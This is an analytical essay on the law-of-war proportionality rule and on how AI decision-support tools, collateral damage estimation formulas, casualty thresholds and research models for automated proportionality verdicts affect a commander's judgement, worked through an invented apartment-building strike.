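# Human control over proportionality judgements when AI supplies the estimates

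## What does the law ask of the person who approves an attack?

The proportionality rule in the law of war forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm means the death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects such as homes. Someone has to make this comparison before the attack, and armed forces increasingly give that person AI decision support, which is software that analyses data and produces estimates, rankings or recommendations for people who decide on the use of force.

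In an invented case, an armed group runs a communications room on the third floor of a six-storey apartment building, with families living in the flats around it. Intelligence analysts believe the operators there will direct an attack on a nearby army post at dawn. The targeting staff proposes to hit the room with one guided bomb at two in the morning. A decision-support tool has matched intercepted signals to the flat, ranked the room near the top of the night's target list and forecast nine civilian deaths. The officer with authority over the strike sees the recommendation, the forecast death toll and an aerial image. She can approve the strike, refuse it or ask the staff for another option.

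### The rule and its terms

The proportionality rule appears in two articles of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977). Article 51(5)(b) counts a disproportionate attack among the indiscriminate attacks that the Protocol bans. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

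"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what is foreseen before the attack. If thirty people die because a family had taken in relatives that evening, and nobody could have known, those deaths do not make the strike unlawful. But if the officer expects clearly excessive deaths and orders the strike anyway, she has broken the rule even if the bomb fails to explode, because Article 57 governs the decision to launch.

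The Protocol does not define "concrete and direct", but the words ordinarily mean that the gain must be specific and must follow from this attack. Stopping the dawn assault qualifies, but a general hope that the group will lose heart after enough strikes does not, or at least the officer would struggle to say what gain she was weighing.

The law sets no number for "excessive" and no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military gain. Nine civilian deaths might be excessive in an attack on a room that relays propaganda, but not in an attack on a room about to direct an assault on a post full of soldiers. Because the harm is weighed against the gain, even a small toll can be unlawful when the gain is trivial. The tool's forecast covers only deaths, but the officer must also weigh injuries and wrecked flats.

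### Precautions come before the weighing

Article 57 opens with a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. Most of its specific duties, which lawyers call precautions in attack, concern avoiding harm rather than justifying it.

The planners must do everything feasible to verify that the room is a military objective. Under Article 52, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A flat is a dwelling, and if there is doubt about whether a dwelling serves military action, the attacker must presume that it does not. The software's signal match is evidence about whether the flat serves military action, and the officer needs some idea of how good that evidence is.

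They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible. A smaller warhead might confine most of the blast to one floor. Timing can also change the number of casualties. Van Hoofstat (2017), in *Targeting*, uses a headquarters as a teaching example. The casualty estimates on her slide appear to be 250 by day and 12 by night, and she adds the restriction "Night time attack only". In an apartment building, a night strike would probably kill more people, since the residents are asleep there at two in the morning and many of them leave after breakfast. If the tool forecasts four deaths at ten o'clock, waiting until then would spare five people according to the forecast, but the dawn attack will already have happened. Whether delay is feasible therefore depends on how far the officer trusts the intelligence about dawn, which the casualty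 forecast does not assess.

Attackers must also give civilians effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on targeting, describes an operation in Afghanistan in September 2003. Military teams used radio broadcasts to tell civilians to avoid the area, and staff assessed the likely collateral damage before a gunship attacked fighters outside a remote village. In the apartment case, a warning would empty the communications room as well as the flats, so the officer may have good grounds to omit it. But if the group's signals also pass through a relay mast on an empty hillside, and destroying the mast would bring a similar advantage, Article 57(3) obliges her to choose the mast.

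These duties continue after approval. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attackers to cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The provision mentions no rank, which suggests that the duty applies to anyone able to stop the attack, including a pilot who sees a crowd in the courtyard. The armed group must also avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas, and it may not use the residents as a shield. The officer remains bound by her own obligations even if the group violates these rules.

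The order matters because an officer who goes straight to the comparison may persuade herself that stopping the dawn attack justifies nine deaths, when a smaller bomb would have killed two. She should weigh only the harm that remains once everyone has done what is feasible to avoid it.

### The reasonable commander

Anyone who reviews the officer's choice afterwards must compare it with what a "reasonable commander" would have decided, meaning a competent commander acting in good faith on the information available at the time. An influential judicial version of this standard comes from the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, convicted him over a campaign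 of sniping and shelling against the city's inhabitants.

The ICTY's digest, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), places the test in paragraph 58 of the judgement. The judges asked whether someone in the attacker's position, who was reasonably well informed and made "reasonable use" of what was known at the time, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They also ruled out hindsight, citing Germany, which declared when ratifying the Protocol that reviewers must judge a decision on what the responsible person could know at the time. Eight other states made similar declarations and no party objected.

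At the trial, the judges applied this test to the shelling of a football match in the Dobrinja district of Sarajevo. Although half of the victims were soldiers, the judges found that, at the planning stage, the attack was clearly expected to cause civilian deaths and injuries that were excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and should rely mainly on "common sense and good faith". Two competent officers could reach opposite conclusions about the apartment building and both stay within the law. Good faith has limits as a defence, though, because the Galić test also depends on what a well-informed person could have expected. An approval can break the rule without being a war crime, since paragraph 59 requires prosecutors to prove that the attacker acted wilfully and knew of circumstances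 that gave rise to an expectation of excessive casualties.

"Reasonable use" is harder to apply when the information comes from software. The officer has the forecast of nine deaths available to her, and arguably also her staff's knowledge that the tool relies on a count of residents from before the war, when half as many people lived in the building. If she never asks where the number came from, it is hard to say that she made reasonable use of the information she had. But she cannot check every input at one in the morning, and the Galić judges did not have to decide how thoroughly a commander must check a machine's estimate.

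Some of the states most relevant to this subject are not parties to the treaty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, the United States and Iran had signed without ratifying, and Israel had not signed. The core duties still bind these states through customary law, which applies without a treaty. In the extracts collected in the ICRC's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic*, the judges treat the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law in all armed conflicts and count disproportionate attacks as one type of indiscriminate attack. On precautions, the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

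### Where the decision sits in the targeting cycle

In a large military, no single person does all of this. US forces spread the work over a targeting cycle, a staged process that runs from setting objectives to assessing the strike, and NATO's version is similar. The Joint Targeting School's *Student Guide* (2017), a US training text, lists six phases. For the apartment building they would run roughly like this:

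1. *End State and Commander's Objectives.* The commander sets the aim, here to stop attacks on army posts in the district.
2. *Target Development and Prioritization.* Analysts find the communications room, verify its military use and rank it against other targets. AI tools enter at this point, searching intercepts, drone footage and intelligence reports for patterns.
3. *Capabilities Analysis.* Specialists compare ways of hitting the room and estimate the civilian harm from each. The result is a collateral damage estimate, a forecast from data on the weapon, the building and the people likely to be present. AI tools can recommend the weapon and contribute to the forecast.
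4. *Commander's Decision and Force Assignment.* The officer weighs the expected harm against the anticipated advantage. If she approves, the staff assigns an aircraft.
5. *Mission Planning and Force Execution.* The crew plans and flies the strike, and those in contact with the target check it again. Militaries reportedly use AI tools here too. New information can reopen the weighing and oblige someone to call off the attack.
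6. *Targeting Assessment.* Analysts examine what the strike did to the target and, if they look, to the people around it. Their findings feed the next round.

In practice, staffs may run targeting steps at the same time, as *JP 3-60* allows. *JP 3-60* also requires the President or the Secretary of Defense to approve certain sensitive targets, including some with a high probability of collateral damage. A strike may also need a higher commander's approval if the expected number of civilian deaths crosses a preset casualty threshold.

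The gap between phases 3 and 4 matters most for the officer. By the time the file reaches her, other people have chosen the target, the weapon and the hour, and have produced the number nine, possibly using software at each step. The law binds the planners as well as the officer who decides, so responsibility is not lost when they hand over the file, but she can weigh only what they give her. The Joint Targeting School teaches that comparing courses of action is subjective and should not become "a mathematical equation", and that the staff must be able to explain to the commander why it prefers one option. This guidance concerns operational plans in general, not proportionality, but an officer who has a figure without the reasons behind it is badly placed to judge either.

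### Decision support is not an autonomous weapon

The tool in the apartment case cannot release a bomb, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the officer had launched a drone with instructions to find and destroy transmitters anywhere in the district, the drone would have selected the building, and she would have had to consider the residents before knowing which building it would attack. With decision support, she has the address and the forecast before the attack, and she can refuse to approve it.

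She may not use that chance. Zhou and Greipl, a legal adviser at the ICRC and a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, argue that a system's outputs may inform legal decisions about an attack but must not replace human judgement. They worry about a "human rubber stamp", a person who launches a strike because of an output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Time pressure, outputs that users cannot trace, and automation bias (the habit of following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants) all make this more likely. Zhou and Greipl still see uses for the software, which can gather information about where civilians are and recommend weapons that would hurt fewer of them. Such a recommendation might have led the officer to choose the smaller bomb in the first place.

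Meaningful human control is enough human involvement for a person to understand, shape and answer for a use of force, though exactly what it requires is disputed. Formal approval is sign-off by a person who has the authority to decide but does not, or cannot, form their own judgement. Either could appear in the records of the apartment strike as an officer's name and a time, 1.40 a.m. What would she have to understand about the forecast of nine deaths, what would she have to weigh for herself, and what would she have to be able to refuse for that entry to record a judgement? Can a person do those things in a war, when the next target is waiting?

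## How are expected civilian deaths turned into a number?

The forecast on the officer's screen comes from a procedure older than today's AI tools. US forces call it collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US commands and services, sets out the steps. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that a later edition is classified, so some details may have changed.

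The procedure uses five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still achieve the attack's aim? If not, how many casualties will the attack cause? Is the harm excessive, and must a higher commander decide? If the answer to the second question is no, or the answer to the third is yes, the target can pass without anyone estimating a death toll.

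### Circles, walls and floor space

Analysts work through up to five levels and normally stop at the first one where the weapon's expected effects would not reach anything civilian. At Level 1 they draw a line around the target wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If nothing civilian lies inside it, and the target itself has no civilian use and poses no special hazard, they rate the strike "low". Otherwise they go on to Level 2, which shrinks the area to the reach of precision-guided weapons. Level 3 shrinks it to the reach of a particular warhead and fuse, Level 4 accounts for how well the neighbouring buildings withstand blast, and Level 5 is the only level that produces a casualty figure.

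The distance that analysts measure out from the target, the collateral effects radius, combines the reach of the warhead's effects with an allowance for error. The bomb may miss the aimpoint, and the aimpoint itself may be slightly wrong. The method combines these two errors as a root sum of squares:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

In an invented example, errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of 10 metres. If warhead fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres, the radius is about 160 metres. The delivery error is the distance within which 90 per cent of bombs should land, so roughly one in ten lands further out.

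A "low" rating still leaves some risk. For Levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the edge of the circle where an unprotected person, standing in the open in a summer uniform, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. For Level 4, they assume that civilians are indoors and instead use a 1 per cent threshold for blast damage to the buildings around them. Level 4 also requires, for most bombs, a fuse that delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside the target, where soil or walls absorb the fragments. This protects people across the street, but in the apartment case the walls that absorb the fragments are those of the families' own flats.

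A brick house and a concrete block fail at different pressures, so the Level 4 tables list a radius for each warhead against each type of structure, with an average for "unknown". The instruction lets an analyst work from either the nearest building or the weakest one nearby, provided that they tell the commander what they assumed. Using the weakest may give a higher casualty estimate.

A building with both military and civilian uses goes to Level 5 whatever the earlier circles show. The analyst multiplies its length, width and number of floors to get the floor area, estimates what fraction lies inside the circle, and looks up how many people such a building usually holds. The lookup table gives people per 1,000 square feet for apartments, schools, religious buildings, stadiums and so on, with separate columns for day, night and special events. The last step applies a casualty factor:

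casualty estimate = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor can only be 1 or 0.25. With a precision-guided bomb, a neighbouring building gets a factor of 1 if any part of it falls within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. Moving the aimpoint by a metre can therefore quadruple the estimate for one house. The analyst adds up the estimates for the buildings, includes any known human shields and rounds up.

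The densities in the table describe what is normal for a region. Commands may replace them with local intelligence, such as observations of when people come and go. If imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must report the extra risk. According to the instruction, nobody can precisely predict who will be there, and staff must never present the estimate as an exact count.

Software does much of this work. One US program, known informally as "Bugsplat", estimates harm from imagery and other data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition, authorised two programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. Another tool, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation algorithm, later became part of the Digital Imagery Exploitation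 Engine, which Defense Daily describes as more streamlined and automated. An analyst can also apply the 2015 method by hand, using the same tables. Automation speeds up drawing the circles and multiplying the figures, but it does not correct a wrong density figure.

When there is no time for any of this, a controller on the ground or the aircrew may make the estimate and give it by radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded form of the method that carries more risk.

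### Three deaths or nine

The apartment building example shows how much the estimate depends on the density figure. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that this time the staff corrected the tool's pre-war count of residents before the file reached the officer, and kept both versions.

| | Pre-war count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 24 | 48 |
| Share at home during the strike | one half | three quarters |
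| People in the building | 12 | 36 |
| Share of those present who die | one quarter | one quarter |
| Expected deaths | 3 | 9 |

Displaced families have moved in with relatives, which doubles the number of residents. Residents have no jobs or schools to go to and the streets are dangerous, so a larger share of them are at home. With twice as many residents, each one and a half times as likely to be home, expected deaths triple. The bomb, the fuse and the walls are the same in both columns. To bring expected deaths from nine back to three by changing the weapon, the planners would need one that killed one in twelve of the people present instead of one in four.

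The same thing happens in the US formula. If the building has 12,000 square feet of floor space, the pre-war count gives one person per 1,000 square feet and the corrected count gives three. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the results are again 3 and 9.

The US worksheet would probably give higher estimates than the officer's, because it reserves the 0.25 factor for buildings near the target. A target building that civilians also use gets a factor of 1 for every part inside the radius, because the method does not assume that walls will shield its occupants from fragments. If the whole building lies inside, the estimates become 12 and 36, compared with the officer's three and nine. The US figures are not strictly death tolls, because the instruction uses the term "casualties", which in military usage normally includes the wounded. Under either model, the change in occupancy triples the estimate.

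An officer who sees only the figure "nine" can't tell whether the staff was unsure about the warhead or about the residents, and the two doubts call for different responses. If the doubt is about the warhead, she can ask for a smaller bomb. If it is about the residents, she first needs another look at the building, though a smaller bomb may still be wise. A range of three to nine would at least have shown her that the estimate was uncertain.

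### What the worksheet leaves out

On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. The bomb had a delayed fuse, which limits harm to the neighbours. According to Defense Daily's account of the US military's report, the bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The commander who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of it for two days. The investigating officer concluded that, had the commander known, his proportionality assessment would have been "drastically different" and he would have refused to approve the strike.

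The Mosul strike involved two acknowledged gaps in the method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method does not account for secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently predict what a weapons cache or fuel tank will do. It also leaves out people whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty, including pedestrians and people in passing cars. People sheltering in a building, as families were in Mosul, are also left out if they are missing from the records and nobody observes them. The Joint Chiefs instruct analysts to watch for gatherings and to use better local data where they have it, but this helps only if analysts have time to watch and a clear view.

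The method also assumes that weapons work as designed, so the estimate doesn't account for a guidance failure that sends the bomb into the building next door. A blast over flat, open ground can reach much further than the tables allow for.

Later harm is harder to include because the basic formula counts people who are inside the affected area when the bomb goes off. The instruction does require specialists to assess floods, toxic clouds and serious environmental damage, and to add their casualty estimates to the total. But suppose the blast also breaks a water main under the apartment building and cuts the power to a clinic two streets away. The basic formula would not count someone outside the affected area who died a week later from dirty water or because a ventilator stopped. Power lines are the clearest example of this gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list lines that carry civilian electricity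 as protected objects, and analysts must try to spare them. If the analysts cannot, and nothing else is at risk, the final rating is still "low".

Many legal scholars and civil society groups argue that attackers must include such harm in the legal weighing when they can foresee it. A commander who knows that the clinic depends on that cable can plainly foresee some of it, but she would have to add it herself because the worksheet has no row for it.

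### What machine learning adds

The weakest input is often the number of people in the building, and machine learning can help most with this estimate. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who advises the Dutch organisation PAX on civilian protection, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures when planning strikes on Iraq in 2003. He later worked with a US university on tools for the Pentagon that would use aggregated phone data to see when people were in a target area.

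For the apartment building, such a tool could detect that phones previously located in another district at night are now in the building. It could also keep updating its estimate. The officer signs at 1.40 and the bomb falls at 2.00. If a bus full of evacuees arrives in between, a live estimate might include them, but a table of normal densities would not.

Counts based on phone data can also be wrong. Suppose the network registers 12 phones in the building. A model trained on peacetime data, in which nearly everyone carries a phone, infers 12 people and therefore forecasts three deaths. But if displaced families share one phone between three people, 36 people are inside and the forecast should be nine. The model also counts too few people when small children have no phones, batteries die during power cuts, or frightened people switch their phones off. It counts too many when a resident has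 two phones. Models can also use images from above, but these show roofs and courtyards, so a model has to guess the number of people indoors from indirect signs like parked cars. A parked car means something different when fuel has run out.

A human analyst who misjudges one building gets one estimate wrong, but a model can repeat the same error across a whole city. If it assumes one phone per person, it will undercount people in every district where families share phones, and the estimates will be so consistent that nobody has a reason to doubt them. The only real check is to compare the forecasts with what happened to the people inside the buildings.

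### Do better estimates save civilians?

There is a good case that collateral damage estimates save civilian lives. An analyst who finds a school inside the estimated damage radius has a reason to try a smaller warhead, a delayed fuse, an offset aimpoint or a different time of day, each of which can save lives. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* argues that critics focus on the operations that went wrong and neglect those in which such efforts worked. This is a fair point about the evidence, because a strike that killed nobody thanks to a smaller bomb seldom makes the news. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* claims that armed drones have dramatically reduced civilian deaths. That claim comes from an association for artillery soldiers and concerns the whole weapon system, so it is little evidence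 about the estimates themselves. The article also concedes that limits of the estimation method still contribute to civilian casualties.

A comparison of forecasts with outcomes is missing. Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how much a particular tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other things affect the outcome. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ. Garlasco added that ground investigations in Afghanistan stopped in 2015, and that without them nobody checks the anticipated deaths against the actual ones.

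Howard is right that isolating one tool's effect is hard, but checking calibration doesn't require it. If staff forecast three deaths for each of a hundred strikes, and investigators later find an average of nine, the model is wrong, whatever the reason. An army can discover this error only if it investigates its strikes.

Calibration would not always favour civilians. In another Defense Daily article, a proponent argues that it would correct underestimates but also give forces more freedom where current figures are too high, and Garlasco makes the same observation. If a more accurate tool lowers a forecast from nine deaths to three, a strike that would have been refused may be approved. If better planning halves the deaths per strike while faster planning triples the number of strikes, total deaths rise by half.

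Accurate occupancy data also does not help when the attackers have chosen the wrong building. According to a footnote by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If this still holds, much of the benefit to civilians would have to come from better identification, because casualty estimates are made on the assumption that the target is correct. Better estimates probably save lives when planners use them to change the plan, but the public record does not show how many.

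### Casualty thresholds

Estimating civilian deaths as a number lets commanders set a limit. US forces called this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, an estimate was rated "low" if it was at or below the value and "high" if it was above. High estimates went to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision, unless they had delegated it.

Suppose the threshold for the apartment strike is five deaths. The pre-war count gives a forecast of three, so the officer can decide for herself, but the corrected count gives nine, so she has to ask for approval. The occupancy assumption therefore determines who makes the decision as well as the forecast they see. The method also lets analysts rate a strike "low" if it meets the threshold at one time of day and they restrict it to that time. The forecast of four deaths at ten in the morning would yield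 "Day attack only", but a daytime strike would be too late here.

According to the chronology in Defense Daily, the United States adopted numerical limits on expected civilian deaths after a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. A limit of 30 applied in Iraq in 2003, and the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" had emerged by 2011. This explains why some accounts say the values were introduced in 2011 yet also report the 2003 limit. For much of the Obama administration the value was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 because, Howard said, it had found them neither effective nor useful.

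Geoffrey Corn, an American scholar of the law of war, says the thresholds for expected civilian deaths were never meant to define how much harm is lawful. In his view, they prompt a commander to refer the decision to a superior. A strike can be disproportionate below the threshold or lawful above it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff partly support him, since they describe the estimate as one input among many and restate the proportionality rule alongside the casualty formula.

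In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Dorsey (2025) counts the cut-off value among the practices that turn a legal and ethical judgement into a number and let that number overshadow humanitarian concerns. The objection is that thresholds cause anchoring, the tendency to judge a quantity by its distance from a figure one has already seen, even an irrelevant one. Nine deaths look modest to an officer when her limit is 30 and terrible when it is zero, though the building and the dawn assault are the same. The law requires her to compare the nine deaths with the assault.

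The 2015 instruction contains some evidence for this worry. It calls the cut-off value the "primary decision aid". Under a limit of 30, an analyst would report a strike with 29 expected casualties as "low", a word that is hard to read as neutral. The instruction's fifth basic question asks both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide, but the appendix on casualties keeps only the second part. That may be loose drafting, since the rule itself appears on the same page, but it is also what one would expect if staff had begun to treat the threshold as the test.

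Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, ran the Predator drone cell on the night a military lawyer stopped an attack on Mullah Omar because four unidentified people stood near him. Gersten told Defense Daily that commanders then wanted numbers agreed in advance so that, with a value of six and four people present, the lawyers could stand down. On this account, the threshold was meant to settle the matter when the count was below it, as well as to prompt discussion when the count was above it. In his experience, asking for higher approval rarely stopped a strike either. When he woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a value of 15, Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. These are one man's memories, and he disliked the system, but they count against the idea that the number only determined who made the decision.

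Even so, abolishing the thresholds may have made things worse. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, argued in the same article that lower values mean fewer civilian casualties, though the article gives no figures. If he is right, commanders respond to the number, as the anchoring objection predicts, and a low anchor can protect people. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the thresholds because they forced commanders to discuss civilian deaths before a campaign began. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a value of zero prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

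Corn and Dorsey can both be right, because Corn describes the purpose of thresholds and Dorsey objects to their effect on the people who use them. An experiment could separate the two by giving officers the same strike file with a limit of 0, 10 or 30 and asking each whether the expected harm is excessive. If their answers follow the limit, the threshold is influencing their judgement as well as routing decisions. US doctrine has had no such limit since 2018, although reporting on Gaza describes preset limits there. Even without a limit, the forecast itself can anchor the officer in the apartment case. If it is three deaths, a later report of displaced families on the upper floors may move her estimate to four or five when it should move it to nine.

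## Can a machine judge whether the harm is excessive?

Even if the forecast of nine deaths in the apartment case were perfect, the officer would still have to decide whether nine is too many. A developer could offer to automate that decision as well. The proportionality rule involves three tasks. Data can settle the first, forecasting civilian harm, and help with the second, forecasting military advantage, but it can do very little for the third, judging whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

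Investigators can check forecasts of civilian harm by counting the dead after enough strikes. Forecasts of military advantage are harder to check. Suppose analysts think that the dawn assault has an 80 per cent chance of going ahead if the communications room keeps working and a 30 per cent chance if the bomb destroys it, and that an assault would kill ten soldiers. On average the strike then saves five soldiers (8 − 3). Analysts could test the 30 per cent against records of how often armed groups attacked on schedule after losing such a room. The 80 per cent is harder to test because nobody sees what would have happened that night without the strike, although analysts can look at similar nights when the army held its fire. Old records also mislead once the group switches to couriers, and some of the advantage may be time or ground gained, which has no obvious unit. Still, evidence can support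 or weaken a forecast of any of these.

No fact plays that role in the third task. Suppose the bomb kills nine residents and the assault never comes. Two officers could agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether nine deaths were excessive, and more drone footage would not settle the disagreement. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because a program that learns from examples needs each one labelled with the answer its designers count as correct. In this task, the label has to come from somebody's judgement.

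### Three deaths against a score of six

Imagine that a tool scores military advantage out of ten and gives the communications room a 6. It still uses the pre-war count of residents, so it forecasts three deaths. To compare the two numbers it needs an exchange rate, the number of civilian deaths it will accept for each point of advantage. It then rates the strike as excessive if

expected deaths > exchange rate × advantage score

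At one death per point, the tool's limit is six deaths, so the strike passes with a forecast of three. At 0.4 deaths per point, the limit is 2.4 and the strike fails. The result changes at 0.5 deaths per point, which is the three forecast deaths divided by the six points. The table adds the corrected forecast of nine deaths and a more permissive rate.

| Deaths accepted per point | Deaths accepted for a score of 6 | Forecast of 3 | Forecast of 9 |
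|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | fails | fails |
| 1 | 6 | passes | fails |
| 2 | 12 | passes | passes |

A better count of the residents tells the staff which forecast to use. No battlefield data tell them which exchange rate to use.

A developer might try to learn the rate from past decisions, but the program would learn only what commanders tolerated. If a general approved every strike with up to one expected death per point and refused the rest, the program could recover the figure of 1 from the files. If many of those approvals were unlawful, it would repeat the mistake in new cases. Court judgements would make better examples, but courts have ruled on few attacks, and cases like the shelling of the football match in Dobrinja give little guidance on cases where it is hard to tell whether the harm is excessive.

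The scale is also a problem, because a score of 6 may mean only that the room matters more than the targets with a 5. Another staff could rank all the targets in the same order and give the room a 4. At 0.6 deaths per point, the first staff would accept 3.6 deaths and the second 2.4, so the same strike would pass in one headquarters and fail in the other. Multiplying the score assumes that every point is worth the same amount and that twice the advantage justifies twice the deaths. The second assumption is not part of the rule.

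The arithmetic also raises an older philosophical problem. A sofa can be compared with a doorway because both have a width in centimetres. Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, argues that proportionality also presupposes a third element to which both civilian losses and military advantage can be related. Without such a common measure, the two are incommensurable.

Some comparisons between civilian harm and military advantage are easy, even without a common unit. Almost anyone would call it excessive to kill forty residents to destroy one spare radio. If nobody could ever compare the two, the proportionality rule would be empty and officers would be no better placed than software. In closer cases people disagree, and an exchange rate then records a choice rather than a measurement. The incommensurability argument therefore shows that a tool with a built-in rate contains a judgement someone has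 already made, perhaps an engineer who knew nothing about the target building, but it does not show that people judge well.

### Models that return a verdict

Some researchers have still tried to model the third task. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Tomasz Zurek, Taylor Woodcock and two colleagues, presents a weighting model for military decision support that compares expected incidental harm with expected military advantage. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands has since built a series of research models, several with colleagues.

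One of these, which Maathuis and Scharringa describe in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), combines a neural network with fuzzy logic. A neural network adjusts its internal settings until its answers fit a set of examples. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. A fuzzy system might treat nine deaths as 0.7 "medium" and 0.3 "high", whereas ordinary logic would treat them as either "high" or not.

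The model has four inputs: civilian injuries, civilian deaths, damage to civilian objects, and military advantage. It calculates how far each input belongs to each level, such as "low" or "high", and uses this to work out how strongly each of its if-then rules applies. Under one sample rule, an attack is highly disproportionate if injuries are low, deaths are high, the attack damages civilian objects and the advantage is very low. The model then combines the rules' results, giving more weight to rules that apply more strongly. Training adjusts, among other things, where "medium" shades into "high".

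Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions of a program. Two gave a simple verdict of proportionate or disproportionate, and matched the recorded answers in 72 per cent of cases without psychological harm and 64 per cent with it. The other two could also choose between three degrees of disproportion, and scored 61 and 68 per cent. The recorded answers build on the group's earlier models, and Maathuis and Scharringa do not say who decided which attacks were proportionate. Even if those answers were all correct, the highest score of 72 per cent would be a poor record for an adviser on bombing.

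Two later models reached 100 per cent. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) describes a program that tries out answers and learns from rewards. Injuries, deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which makes 54 possible cases. For each case the program answers "proportional" or "disproportional", and it receives +10 points if the answer matches an "expert rule" and −10 if it does not.

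The program keeps a value, Q, for each possible answer to each case. After every attempt it updates the value:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next case − old Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. In the first model, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. All values start at zero, so a correct first answer gets a value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and a wrong one gets −1. The program usually picks the answer with the higher value, but one time in ten it picks an answer at random. After a few thousand rounds, the expert's answer has the higher value in all 54 cases.

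The first model leaves out psychological harm and ends with 34 proportionate cases and 20 disproportionate ones. The second counts psychological harm as part of injury, learns in smaller steps and ends with 32 and 22. Counting psychological harm thus shifted the balance by two cases out of 54. That shift reflects the experts' rule, though, since the program copied the rule's answers.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Maathuis measured accuracy on the same 54 cases that the program learned from. A list of the 54 answers would also score 100 per cent. If the experts had swapped every "proportional" for "disproportional", the program would have learned the reversed answers just as well. In a follow-up, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (2026), Maathuis used two other learning methods with the same cases and rewards.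 PPO also scored 100 per cent. SARSA scored about 44 per cent when psychological harm was left out and 41 per cent when it was counted. If the answers were the same as in the first study, a program that always replied "proportional" would have scored 63 and 59 per cent. These scores measure how well an algorithm memorises the experts' answers, not whether those answers are legally correct.

Maathuis nevertheless sees Q-learning as "a promising pathway toward autonomous systems that respect legal and moral boundaries", but notes that future work should add uncertainty and incomplete information. To apply the table to the apartment strike, someone must first decide whether nine deaths count as low, medium or high. If "medium" runs from five to twenty, the program treats nine deaths the same as nineteen but differently from three. The four inputs also omit whether a smaller bomb would have killed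 only two people. The program could therefore return "proportional" for a strike that breaks the law because the planners skipped a feasible precaution.

Another of her models is further from the legal rule. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* (2026), Maathuis fills a grid of 50 by 50 cells with verdicts from an expert table, then repeatedly changes each cell to the majority verdict of its eight neighbours. This might help to study conformity among staff officers, but it would be the wrong way to assess a strike, because the rule requires attackers to weigh each attack on its own facts and not on neighbouring verdicts. The results are also unreliable, because in the physical-harm case the share of proportionate cells falls to about 2 per cent according to the text but rises to about 94 per cent according to the results table.

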